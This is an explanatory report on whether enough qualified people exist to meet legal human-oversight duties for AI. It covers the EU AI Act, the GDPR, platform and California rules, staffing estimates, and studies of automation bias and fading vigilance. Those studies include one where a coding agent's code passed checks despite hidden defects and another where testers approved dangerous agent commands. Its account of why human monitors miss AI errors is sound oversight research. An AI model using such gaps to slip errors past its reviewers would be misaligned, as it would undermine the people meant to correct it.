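# Will there be enough qualified people to carry out legally required human oversight of AI?

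## What is human oversight of AI, and why might there be too few people to do it?

Human oversight of AI is supervision of an AI system by people who can understand, question and override its output, and who can stop the system. Many laws now require it where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, and require the people doing it to be competent. Almost none of these laws specify how many such people an organisation needs or where they should come from.

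Suppose a recruiter at a large company is responsible for an AI system that scores every job application and ranks the applicants. The recruiter has to notice and correct the system's mistakes, such as an error about someone's work history. The recruiter is an overseer, the person an organisation assigns to supervise an AI system, whether or not that person looks at each decision. An overseer who examines individual cases is a reviewer. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The provider is the company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name.

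The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies a tool that ranks job applicants as a high-risk AI system, so the tool must meet the law's strictest requirements for permitted systems. Those requirements were originally due to apply to hiring tools in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains.

One recruiter may have roughly 3,400 applications open at once. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports about 254 applicants for each job on the hiring platform Greenhouse, and tens of thousands for a single role at famous companies. Employ, another recruiting-software firm, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 a year earlier, according to HR Dive. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* reports that a recruiter fills 13.4 jobs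 at once on average. The 3,400 figure is 13.4 jobs multiplied by Greenhouse's 254 applicants. It is rough because it combines two companies' customers, and both companies sell software for handling large numbers of applications.

If we assume that a fair reading takes five minutes, the pile takes about 283 hours to read. Employ's customers needed 63.5 days on average to fill a job, and a full-time employee works about 280 hours in that time. Reading every application would take one employee all of those hours and leave no time for interviews. "Recruiters can't go through thousands of applications," says Nichol Bradford of SHRM, the American association for human resources staff.

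An obvious response is to trust the ranking and read only the applications at the top. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how they use these tools in practice. The tools commonly analyse written applications and skills tests to produce a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. Employers generally told hiring managers to review the scores, and most believed that this kept a human in charge of the decision. The ICO disagreed in many cases, and according to the *Introduction* to its findings, 16 of the 37 employers it contacted in 2025 were probably making decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement. That share can't be generalised to all employers, because the ICO chose ones that seemed likely to use such tools, and its *Recruitment rewired* relies on voluntary conversations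 rather than an audit. But the findings do show how easily an employer can mistake nominal oversight for real oversight. Oversight is nominal when it satisfies a rule on paper but the person responsible lacks the time, skill, information or authority to change the outcome. Only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates, according to figures that Axios (2026) published.

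### In the loop, on the loop, or checking samples

An employer can place the recruiter in several positions relative to the software. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate, because nothing passes until somebody opens it, and the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect the process but isn't needed to keep it running. On this account, a compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the person signs everything.

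The same recruiter can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. Suppose the software ranks 254 applicants, the recruiter reads the top 50 and invites some of them to interview, and the software sends the other 204 a rejection overnight. The recruiter is in the loop for the interview invitations, but is on the loop for the 204 rejections only if the recruiter can see and reverse them. It would therefore be true that "a human reviews the decisions" about whom to invite, but not necessarily the 204 rejections.

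When there are too many cases to read, reviewers usually check a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because a person can still stop a harmful output before it takes effect. But its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also covers welfare and healthcare triage, where volumes often make it impractical to look at every case, so a reviewer can examine a representative subset instead. The review share is the fraction of a system's decisions that a person examines.

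The EDPS acknowledges that sampling has drawbacks. The reviewer normally sees a decision after it has taken effect, so a wrongly rejected applicant has already been turned away. Applicants outside the sample may never learn of an error, and a small sample can miss that the software does badly with one small group of people. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. An employer could also hold back a whole batch of rejections until somebody has checked it. Baum and Laux would class this as a slower form of real-time monitoring, since the reviewer can still change the decisions.

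Oversight also involves people who never review individual outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, developers look for problems across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Counting only front-line reviewers therefore underestimates the number of people involved in oversight.

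### From decisions to people

The number of reviewers an organisation needs equals the number of decisions in a year, times the share that people review, times the hours each review takes, divided by the hours one person works in a year. The result is in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee over a year, taken here as 1,600 hours.

The workload for monitoring depends instead on how long the system runs and how many people have to watch it at a time, plus any time they spend stepping in. The table compares the arrangements for an imaginary employer with 100,000 applications a year, again assuming five minutes per application.

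| Arrangement | Hours a year | FTE | FTE if applications double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every application | 8,333 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Read a 10% sample | 833 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One person monitors, 40 hours a week | 2,080 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One person monitors around the clock | 8,760 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The same software, handling the same applications, can take half of one person's working time or occupy more than five people, depending on the type of oversight. With monitoring, a company doesn't need more staff when applications double, but the person at the screen then has half as much attention for each one.

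The time per review matters just as much, and it varies widely with the task. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes a moment, while judging whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer. Reading every application in the table's example would take about one person at one minute each, and nearly sixteen people at fifteen minutes each.

Good oversight practice tends to increase the number of people needed. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods for people who handle high-stakes or distressing decisions. All of these reduce the hours of review an employer gets from each employee. The checklist also includes independent oversight by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact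 on individuals' rights, which at least doubles the reviewing time for those decisions.

To work out how many mistakes reviewers catch, one also needs the detection rate, the fraction of the AI errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants. A random 10% sample puts about 100 of those errors in front of a reviewer, and with a detection rate of one half the reviewer catches about 50, leaving about 950 applicants wrongly rejected. Employers can more easily measure the override rate, the fraction of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, but it is hard to interpret by itself because a reviewer who changes almost nothing may have excellent software or may not be reading the outputs.

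### What "qualified" can mean

The staffing problem is much larger because not everybody can do the work. *Article 26* of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to give them support. In practice, overseers need to know the field, understand the AI system, and have the power to overrule it.

Reviewers need to know the field to see that an output is wrong. The EDPS notes that someone overseeing software that looks for disease in MRI scans may need to be a radiologist, and someone overseeing credit scoring may need a background in finance. A recruiter for a building firm should know that gaps between jobs are normal in seasonal trades, even if the software marks applicants down for them.

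The overseer also needs to know what the software can and cannot do, which mistakes it has made before, and what to do when it repeats them. Even twenty years of working in recruitment won't teach this. The EDPS checklist warns that an update which changes the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, so an employer may have to train the same person repeatedly.

Employers can give overseers authority immediately, but often don't. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of the British regulator's position, a human must be able to genuinely influence the outcome before it is applied, and have the authority and competence to change it. Under the EDPS checklist, the job description should state explicitly that the overseer may override the system, and overseers should be protected from reprisals if they halt it.

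It is hard to find all of these qualifications in one person. A senior recruiter knows hiring and can overrule a ranking, but may not know how the score is calculated. The provider's engineers understand the score but have no say in whom the employer hires. A well-trained junior recruiter might spot the error but not dare to contradict a ranking that the head of department likes. Organisations can divide the work among several people, as Gaube and colleagues expect many will, but then somebody has to make sure that the person who sees the problem can reach the person who can stop it. Any estimate of the supply depends heavily on whether it includes the many people who know hiring or only the far fewer who have all the qualifications.

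### Four positions on the shortage

Some people think there won't be a shortage, because the requirement is light and existing staff can absorb it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be equipped for their task "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could add oversight to a recruiter's duties and keep the amount of review small. Some workers may already have part of the skill. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, points to data protection staff, whose field has long had rules on human intervention in automated decisions.

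Others expect human checking capacity to become the main limit on the use of AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call it the binding constraint on growth. The argument is that software can multiply the number of decisions at little cost, while a reviewer's day stays the same length. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when reviewing capacity grows slowly, anybody can submit material, and producing more of it costs little, review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Hiring fits these conditions rather well, now that applicants use AI to write and send their applications.

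A more radical view is that the number of overseers doesn't matter, because people are bad at overseeing AI. Its adherents point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, summarised in *READY or Not* (2026), which found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from a system without that design, and they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Ben Green, a critic of oversight rules whom Gaube and colleagues cite, argues that some oversight may not be humanly possible.

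Others expect better tools to close any gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write software, proposes using automated monitoring to direct scarce human attention to the cases that need judgement, while leaving the final decision to a named person. In hiring, the recruiter would open only the applications that a monitoring program had flagged, with the relevant evidence already on the screen. In a bolder version, AI systems would check one another's work and call in a person only when they disagreed. Either way, the recruiter would read fewer applications and spend less time on each, so a small staff could be responsible for a very large number of decisions.

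## What do the laws require of the overseer, and do they say how many are needed?

The EU AI Act divides human oversight between the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee (Article 14), and the deployer, which must find the people to oversee it (Article 26). Neither article sets what share of cases people must review or a minimum time per case. The Act does give one number, in a rule about identifying people by their faces or other bodily features, but that rule covers only a small part of the field.

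### What the provider has to make possible

Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act. For the recruiter with the ranking software, the list means roughly this:

- Understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it misbehaves, for instance when it suddenly gives every graduate of one college a score of zero.
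- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret a score correctly, so that the recruiter knows whether 62 out of 100 means a weak applicant or an application with little information in it.
- Decide in any particular situation not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt the software with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements apply to the product. The provider must supply software that enables the recruiter to do all five things, and it can comply even if the recruiter never opens the monitoring screen. The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest, because a provider could argue that a warning banner keeps the recruiter aware of the bias, whether or not the recruiter resists it.

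Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the software or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must also describe them in the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow.

The instructions could therefore make a staffing level binding. If the instructions for a scan-reading system required a radiologist to confirm every negative result, a hospital would need enough radiologists to do it. But the Act doesn't require a provider to be that specific, and a company that sells software as a way to save labour has little commercial reason to be.

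### The rule that requires two people

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, the use of a database of faces or other features to identify people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Before the deployer acts on an identification, at least two people must separately verify and confirm it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's logs must show who they were.

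Suppose a football stadium compares faces in the crowd with a list of banned fans, and the software reports 40 matches at one game. Two people must each check all 40 before the stadium throws anyone out, which makes 80 checks. Nobody has to check the thousands of faces that the software didn't match. The work therefore grows with the number of matches, and reviewers never see a banned fan whom the software misses.

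The two-person rule can be less of a burden than it sounds. According to recital 73 of the Act, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and they may work for different organisations. The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are the obvious users of this technology, so national legislators could lift the rule for much of the use it was meant to cover. They couldn't remove people altogether, because the Act forbids police using the technology to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output.

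### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't define these terms. Article 3, which defines about seventy others, doesn't define them either. The Act mentions no degree, licence, exam or number of training hours for overseers. An employer decides whether its recruiter is competent to oversee the AI, and has to defend that judgement if an authority asks.

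The requirement for "support" might matter most for staffing. An authority could reasonably argue that a recruiter with 3,400 open applications and no spare hours lacks the necessary support, however well trained. But an employer would cite its freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources.

Deployers have other duties that take up staff time. They must monitor the system's operation, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that already bind them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

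These requirements don't specify how closely the recruiter has to watch the software. On a lenient reading, one trained recruiter who checks its results every week and can switch it off satisfies both articles, because neither requires anyone to look at any particular output. A stricter reading relies on the power to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which the recruiter can't use on a rejection that the software sends overnight and nobody sees. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which is hard to reconcile with never looking at most of what it does.

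For the imaginary employer with 100,000 applications a year, the light reading takes a few hours of work a week. The strict reading requires 5.2 FTE if it means spending five minutes on every application. The light reading seems to fit the text better, since Article 14(5) shows that legislators spelled out a duty to check each case when they wanted one. But because oversight has to match the risk, an authority could still expect much more from an employer whose software rejects people by itself than from one whose software only suggests whom to interview.

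### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of the oversight articles, Articles 14 and 26. Its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the consolidated text contains no new wording in either oversight article. The regulation did change when the duties begin and which systems they apply to.

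The new date for hiring tools, 2 December 2027, also applies to other systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit-scoring software. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The high-risk duties don't apply to a ranking tool if its provider sold the first copy before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards. This exemption also covers employers that buy the tool later. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Software companies revise their products often, so the exemption may not last long for most hiring tools, although it's debatable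 which changes count as "significant". The need for overseers will therefore probably build up over several years.

The amendments also open two gaps for AI in products. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other requirements, where product safety law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Machinery now falls outside most of the AI Act. The Commission must write the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, into the machinery rules by August 2028, but Article 26 isn't on the list of provisions to carry over. A factory may therefore get a machine that its staff can oversee, but have no duty under the AI Act to assign anyone competent to oversee it.

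The change to Article 4 affects far more organisations, because that article covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Legislators justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. Article 26(2) separately sets a stricter competence requirement, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, an employer can meet the AI Act's training rule by offering a course, even if its recruiter barely understands the ranking software.

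### A human in the loop doesn't make a system low-risk

Article 6(3) seems to let an employer avoid these requirements by having a recruiter make the final decision. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers software that performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format, and some kinds of preparatory work.

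The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would close most of this loophole. Under the draft, adding a human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox identifies the role of human oversight as one of the draft's main subjects.

The Act's text supports the Commission. Article 14 expressly covers software that makes recommendations for people to decide on, so its drafters clearly expected high-risk systems to have human decision-makers. If having a human reviewer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, an employer would escape the oversight duty by appointing the reviewer that the duty requires. A listed system that profiles people is also always high-risk, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's likely performance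 at work, which is more or less what hiring software that ranks applicants does.

General-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that can draft letters as well as rank applicants, can also be high-risk under the draft. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A small employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a ranking tool might therefore have to design the oversight measures as well as find the overseer, even if it never bought a product labelled as high-risk.

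The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

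### Guidance on the oversight duty is still missing

The draft only helps an organisation work out whether its system is high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that guidance on complying with the duties is to follow. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the list of provisions that the Commission has to explain, so deployers should eventually get official advice on choosing and supporting overseers, but the regulation sets no date for this advice. The deadline of 1 August 2027 applies to separate guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law.

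Technical standards could also make the duty more precise, because a system that conforms to an official European standard counts as complying with the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on the provider's quality management. The rest are still in development.

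Authorities may learn more about staffing from the assessments required by Article 27. Before using a system, some deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the national authority of the results. If deployers had to state in the template how many overseers they have and how many cases each one handles, authorities would get their first comparable figures. Those figures would leave out most private employers, because Article 27 doesn't cover ordinary hiring.

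### Other laws that call for a person

Several laws already in force are more specific about when a person has to act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

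Article 22 of the GDPR sets no qualifications for the human reviewer. Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, say the review must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice extended the article to some credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act don't change Article 22, though the Commission proposed rewording it in a separate bill in November 2025.

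If a recruiter genuinely decides each case, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. This gives employers a reason to involve people in the process, or at least to claim that they have. The ranking software is still high-risk under the AI Act, however, and the Act regulates the people involved.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain through a platform's internal system if it removes their post or suspends their account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone. The duty has applied generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. The Act doesn't define "appropriately qualified". Because it says "under the supervision of" staff rather than "by" staff, a platform could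 argue that one member of staff may supervise the automated handling of many complaints.

The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review and must get a written reply with reasons within two weeks. The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Its overseers need competence, training and authority, including the power to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal for using that power. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so a platform's exact duties depend on what its country has enacted.

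California has gone furthest on professional qualifications. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues of the case, may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law followed reports of insurers' doctors signing denials in bulk. It rules out that practice on paper but sets no minimum time for reading a file.

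The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside them, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is probably the clearest definition of a reviewer in any of these laws.

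A Californian business that doesn't review every decision must generally let people opt out of the automated process, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer. An employer needn't offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Separate employment rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep records for four years, but don't require a human reviewer.

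South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services built on it, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. The Act itself does not specify what qualifications these supervisors need. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Per decision, on request, or for the whole system

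For staffing, these laws differ mainly in what triggers the work. Some duties require a person for each decision of a certain kind. Others begin only when somebody complains, or apply to the system as a whole without requiring anyone to review a particular case.

| Law | Type of duty | Required of the person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whole system | Competence, training, authority | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
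| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Per decision | The same, for two people | Applies from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request | Authority and competence, according to regulators | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | On request | "Appropriately qualified" | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | All three types | Competence, training, authority | National laws were due on 2 December 2026 |
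| California SB 1120 | Per decision | Health licence and relevant clinical competence | In force |
| California privacy regulations | On request, unless a human reviews each decision | Ability to interpret the output, authority to change the decision | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Whole system | Not specified in the Act | In force, with fines on hold |

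Suppose a California insurer receives 100,000 requests for treatment a year and its software recommends refusing 10,000 of them. If a doctor spends fifteen minutes on each refusal, the insurer needs about 1.6 full-time equivalent (FTE) doctors. At one minute each, it needs about 0.1. All of these figures are assumptions. The law doesn't set the number of refusals or the minutes spent on each, but it does specify who must do the work, so the insurer can't replace the doctors with cheaper staff when refusals increase.

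A duty to review decisions only when someone complains usually creates much less work. If 2% of the people affected by 100,000 decisions asked for a review, again at fifteen minutes each, the organisation would need about 0.3 FTE. The 2% is also an assumption, and the real rate depends partly on the organisation, since people can't contest a decision if they don't know software made it. A company that makes its complaint form hard to find will need fewer reviewers than one that links to it in every rejection letter.

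Duties to oversee a whole system are the hardest to turn into a number of people. The AI Act's main oversight duty is one of these. Depending on how authorities interpret it, an employer could need anything from a few hours of work a week to several full-time staff.

### Does any of them set a staffing ratio?

None of these laws sets a staffing ratio in the narrow sense of a required number of overseers per thousand decisions or a maximum caseload for one reviewer. Legislators do set such numbers in some other fields.

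The AI Act's two-person rule comes closest to setting a number. It requires two people to confirm each identification, which doubles the work. But it doesn't limit how many identifications the same pair may confirm in an hour, so two tired employees could do this all day and still comply.

The Platform Work Directive comes closer than the AI Act to regulating the total number of overseers. It requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight and evaluation. A court or labour inspector could decide that two reviewers for 50,000 couriers aren't sufficient, which would be hard under the AI Act's wording. But the directive gives platforms no figure for how many people to hire.

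Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation for each EU language, and those people's qualifications and training. Outsiders can therefore see when a language has very few moderators, but the article doesn't set a minimum number.

When the Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in 2026, they considered staff numbers only for the regulator. They want the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to have "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise, but they gave no figure for that either.

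## How much AI work can one person check properly?

The law sets no caseload, so employers have to work out how many decisions each reviewer can handle. A caseload is workable only if the share of errors the reviewer catches doesn't fall during the day, and timing the work doesn't measure that. A recruiter who needs five minutes per application can read twelve an hour, and can keep up that pace all day while catching fewer errors in the afternoon than in the morning.

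### Fading attention and rare errors

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators overlooked submarines. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that volunteers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that. Anybody paying attention could see a jump, so skill had little to do with the misses.

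The AI company Anthropic reports a similar decline among people who supervise Claude Code, its AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

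Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic checker to replace these requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and developers with their own files at risk might do better. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-ray images of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The usual explanation is that people learn that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer and stop looking sooner.

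Good software is harder to oversee because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a recruiter checks 100,000 decisions and misses errors at the rates Wolfe found, although applying those rates to job applications is a leap. The recruiter would miss 1,600 of the 10,000 errors if the software got one decision in ten wrong, and 300 of the 1,000 errors if it got one in a hundred wrong. Applicants are much better off with the more accurate software, but 140 more of them lose out than if the recruiter's miss rate had stayed at 16% instead of rising to 30%.

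People check an AI's work more carefully after it visibly fails, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the supplied checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failed check and then one correct task. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

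Reviewers can't easily tell when they have missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

### Following the machine, or ignoring it

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues ran one of the standard experiments on automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, which were always right. Some students also had an automatic aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took it in about 65% of cases.

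Recruiters have no known right answer to check AI suggestions against. In a University of Washington experiment reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. They chose once without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. Their choices came to mirror the bias in the suggestions.

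The largest test of whether professionals correct discriminatory advice is the Joint Research Centre experiment reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Overseers followed fair advice no more often than unfair advice. In the experiment's first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither.

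Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more when an applicant they chose had performed well.

The participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

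Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. So they still let the generic AI's discrimination through, even though they ignored much of the advice. They followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched their existing preferences, and overrode the fair AI to pick the kind of candidate they liked.

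This is evidence against the idea that a warned and experienced professional will neutralise a biased system. It's weaker evidence about real hiring, because the stakes were a few euros and nobody had to defend a choice to a colleague. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of the combined human-AI decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

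### Too little time

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every grade anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be too generous. Content moderators with daily quotas face similar time pressure for whole shifts.

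The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how long careful checking takes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But nobody assigned those times, and the longer average presumably includes time spent repairing the defect after noticing it. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have led participants to catch the defects they missed.

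A better display can save reviewers time without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An employer that timed its reviewers would count this as a success and might give them more cases.

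### Do people and AI do better together?

Even a reviewer who catches errors can make the results worse by overruling correct outputs. The claim that people are bad at overseeing AI is based on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human in the loop does.

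Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gain was fairly large, at 0.64, and the loss was 0.23. Both figures are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages as a fraction of the typical spread in scores.

That average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that shows both effects with the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's score by itself.

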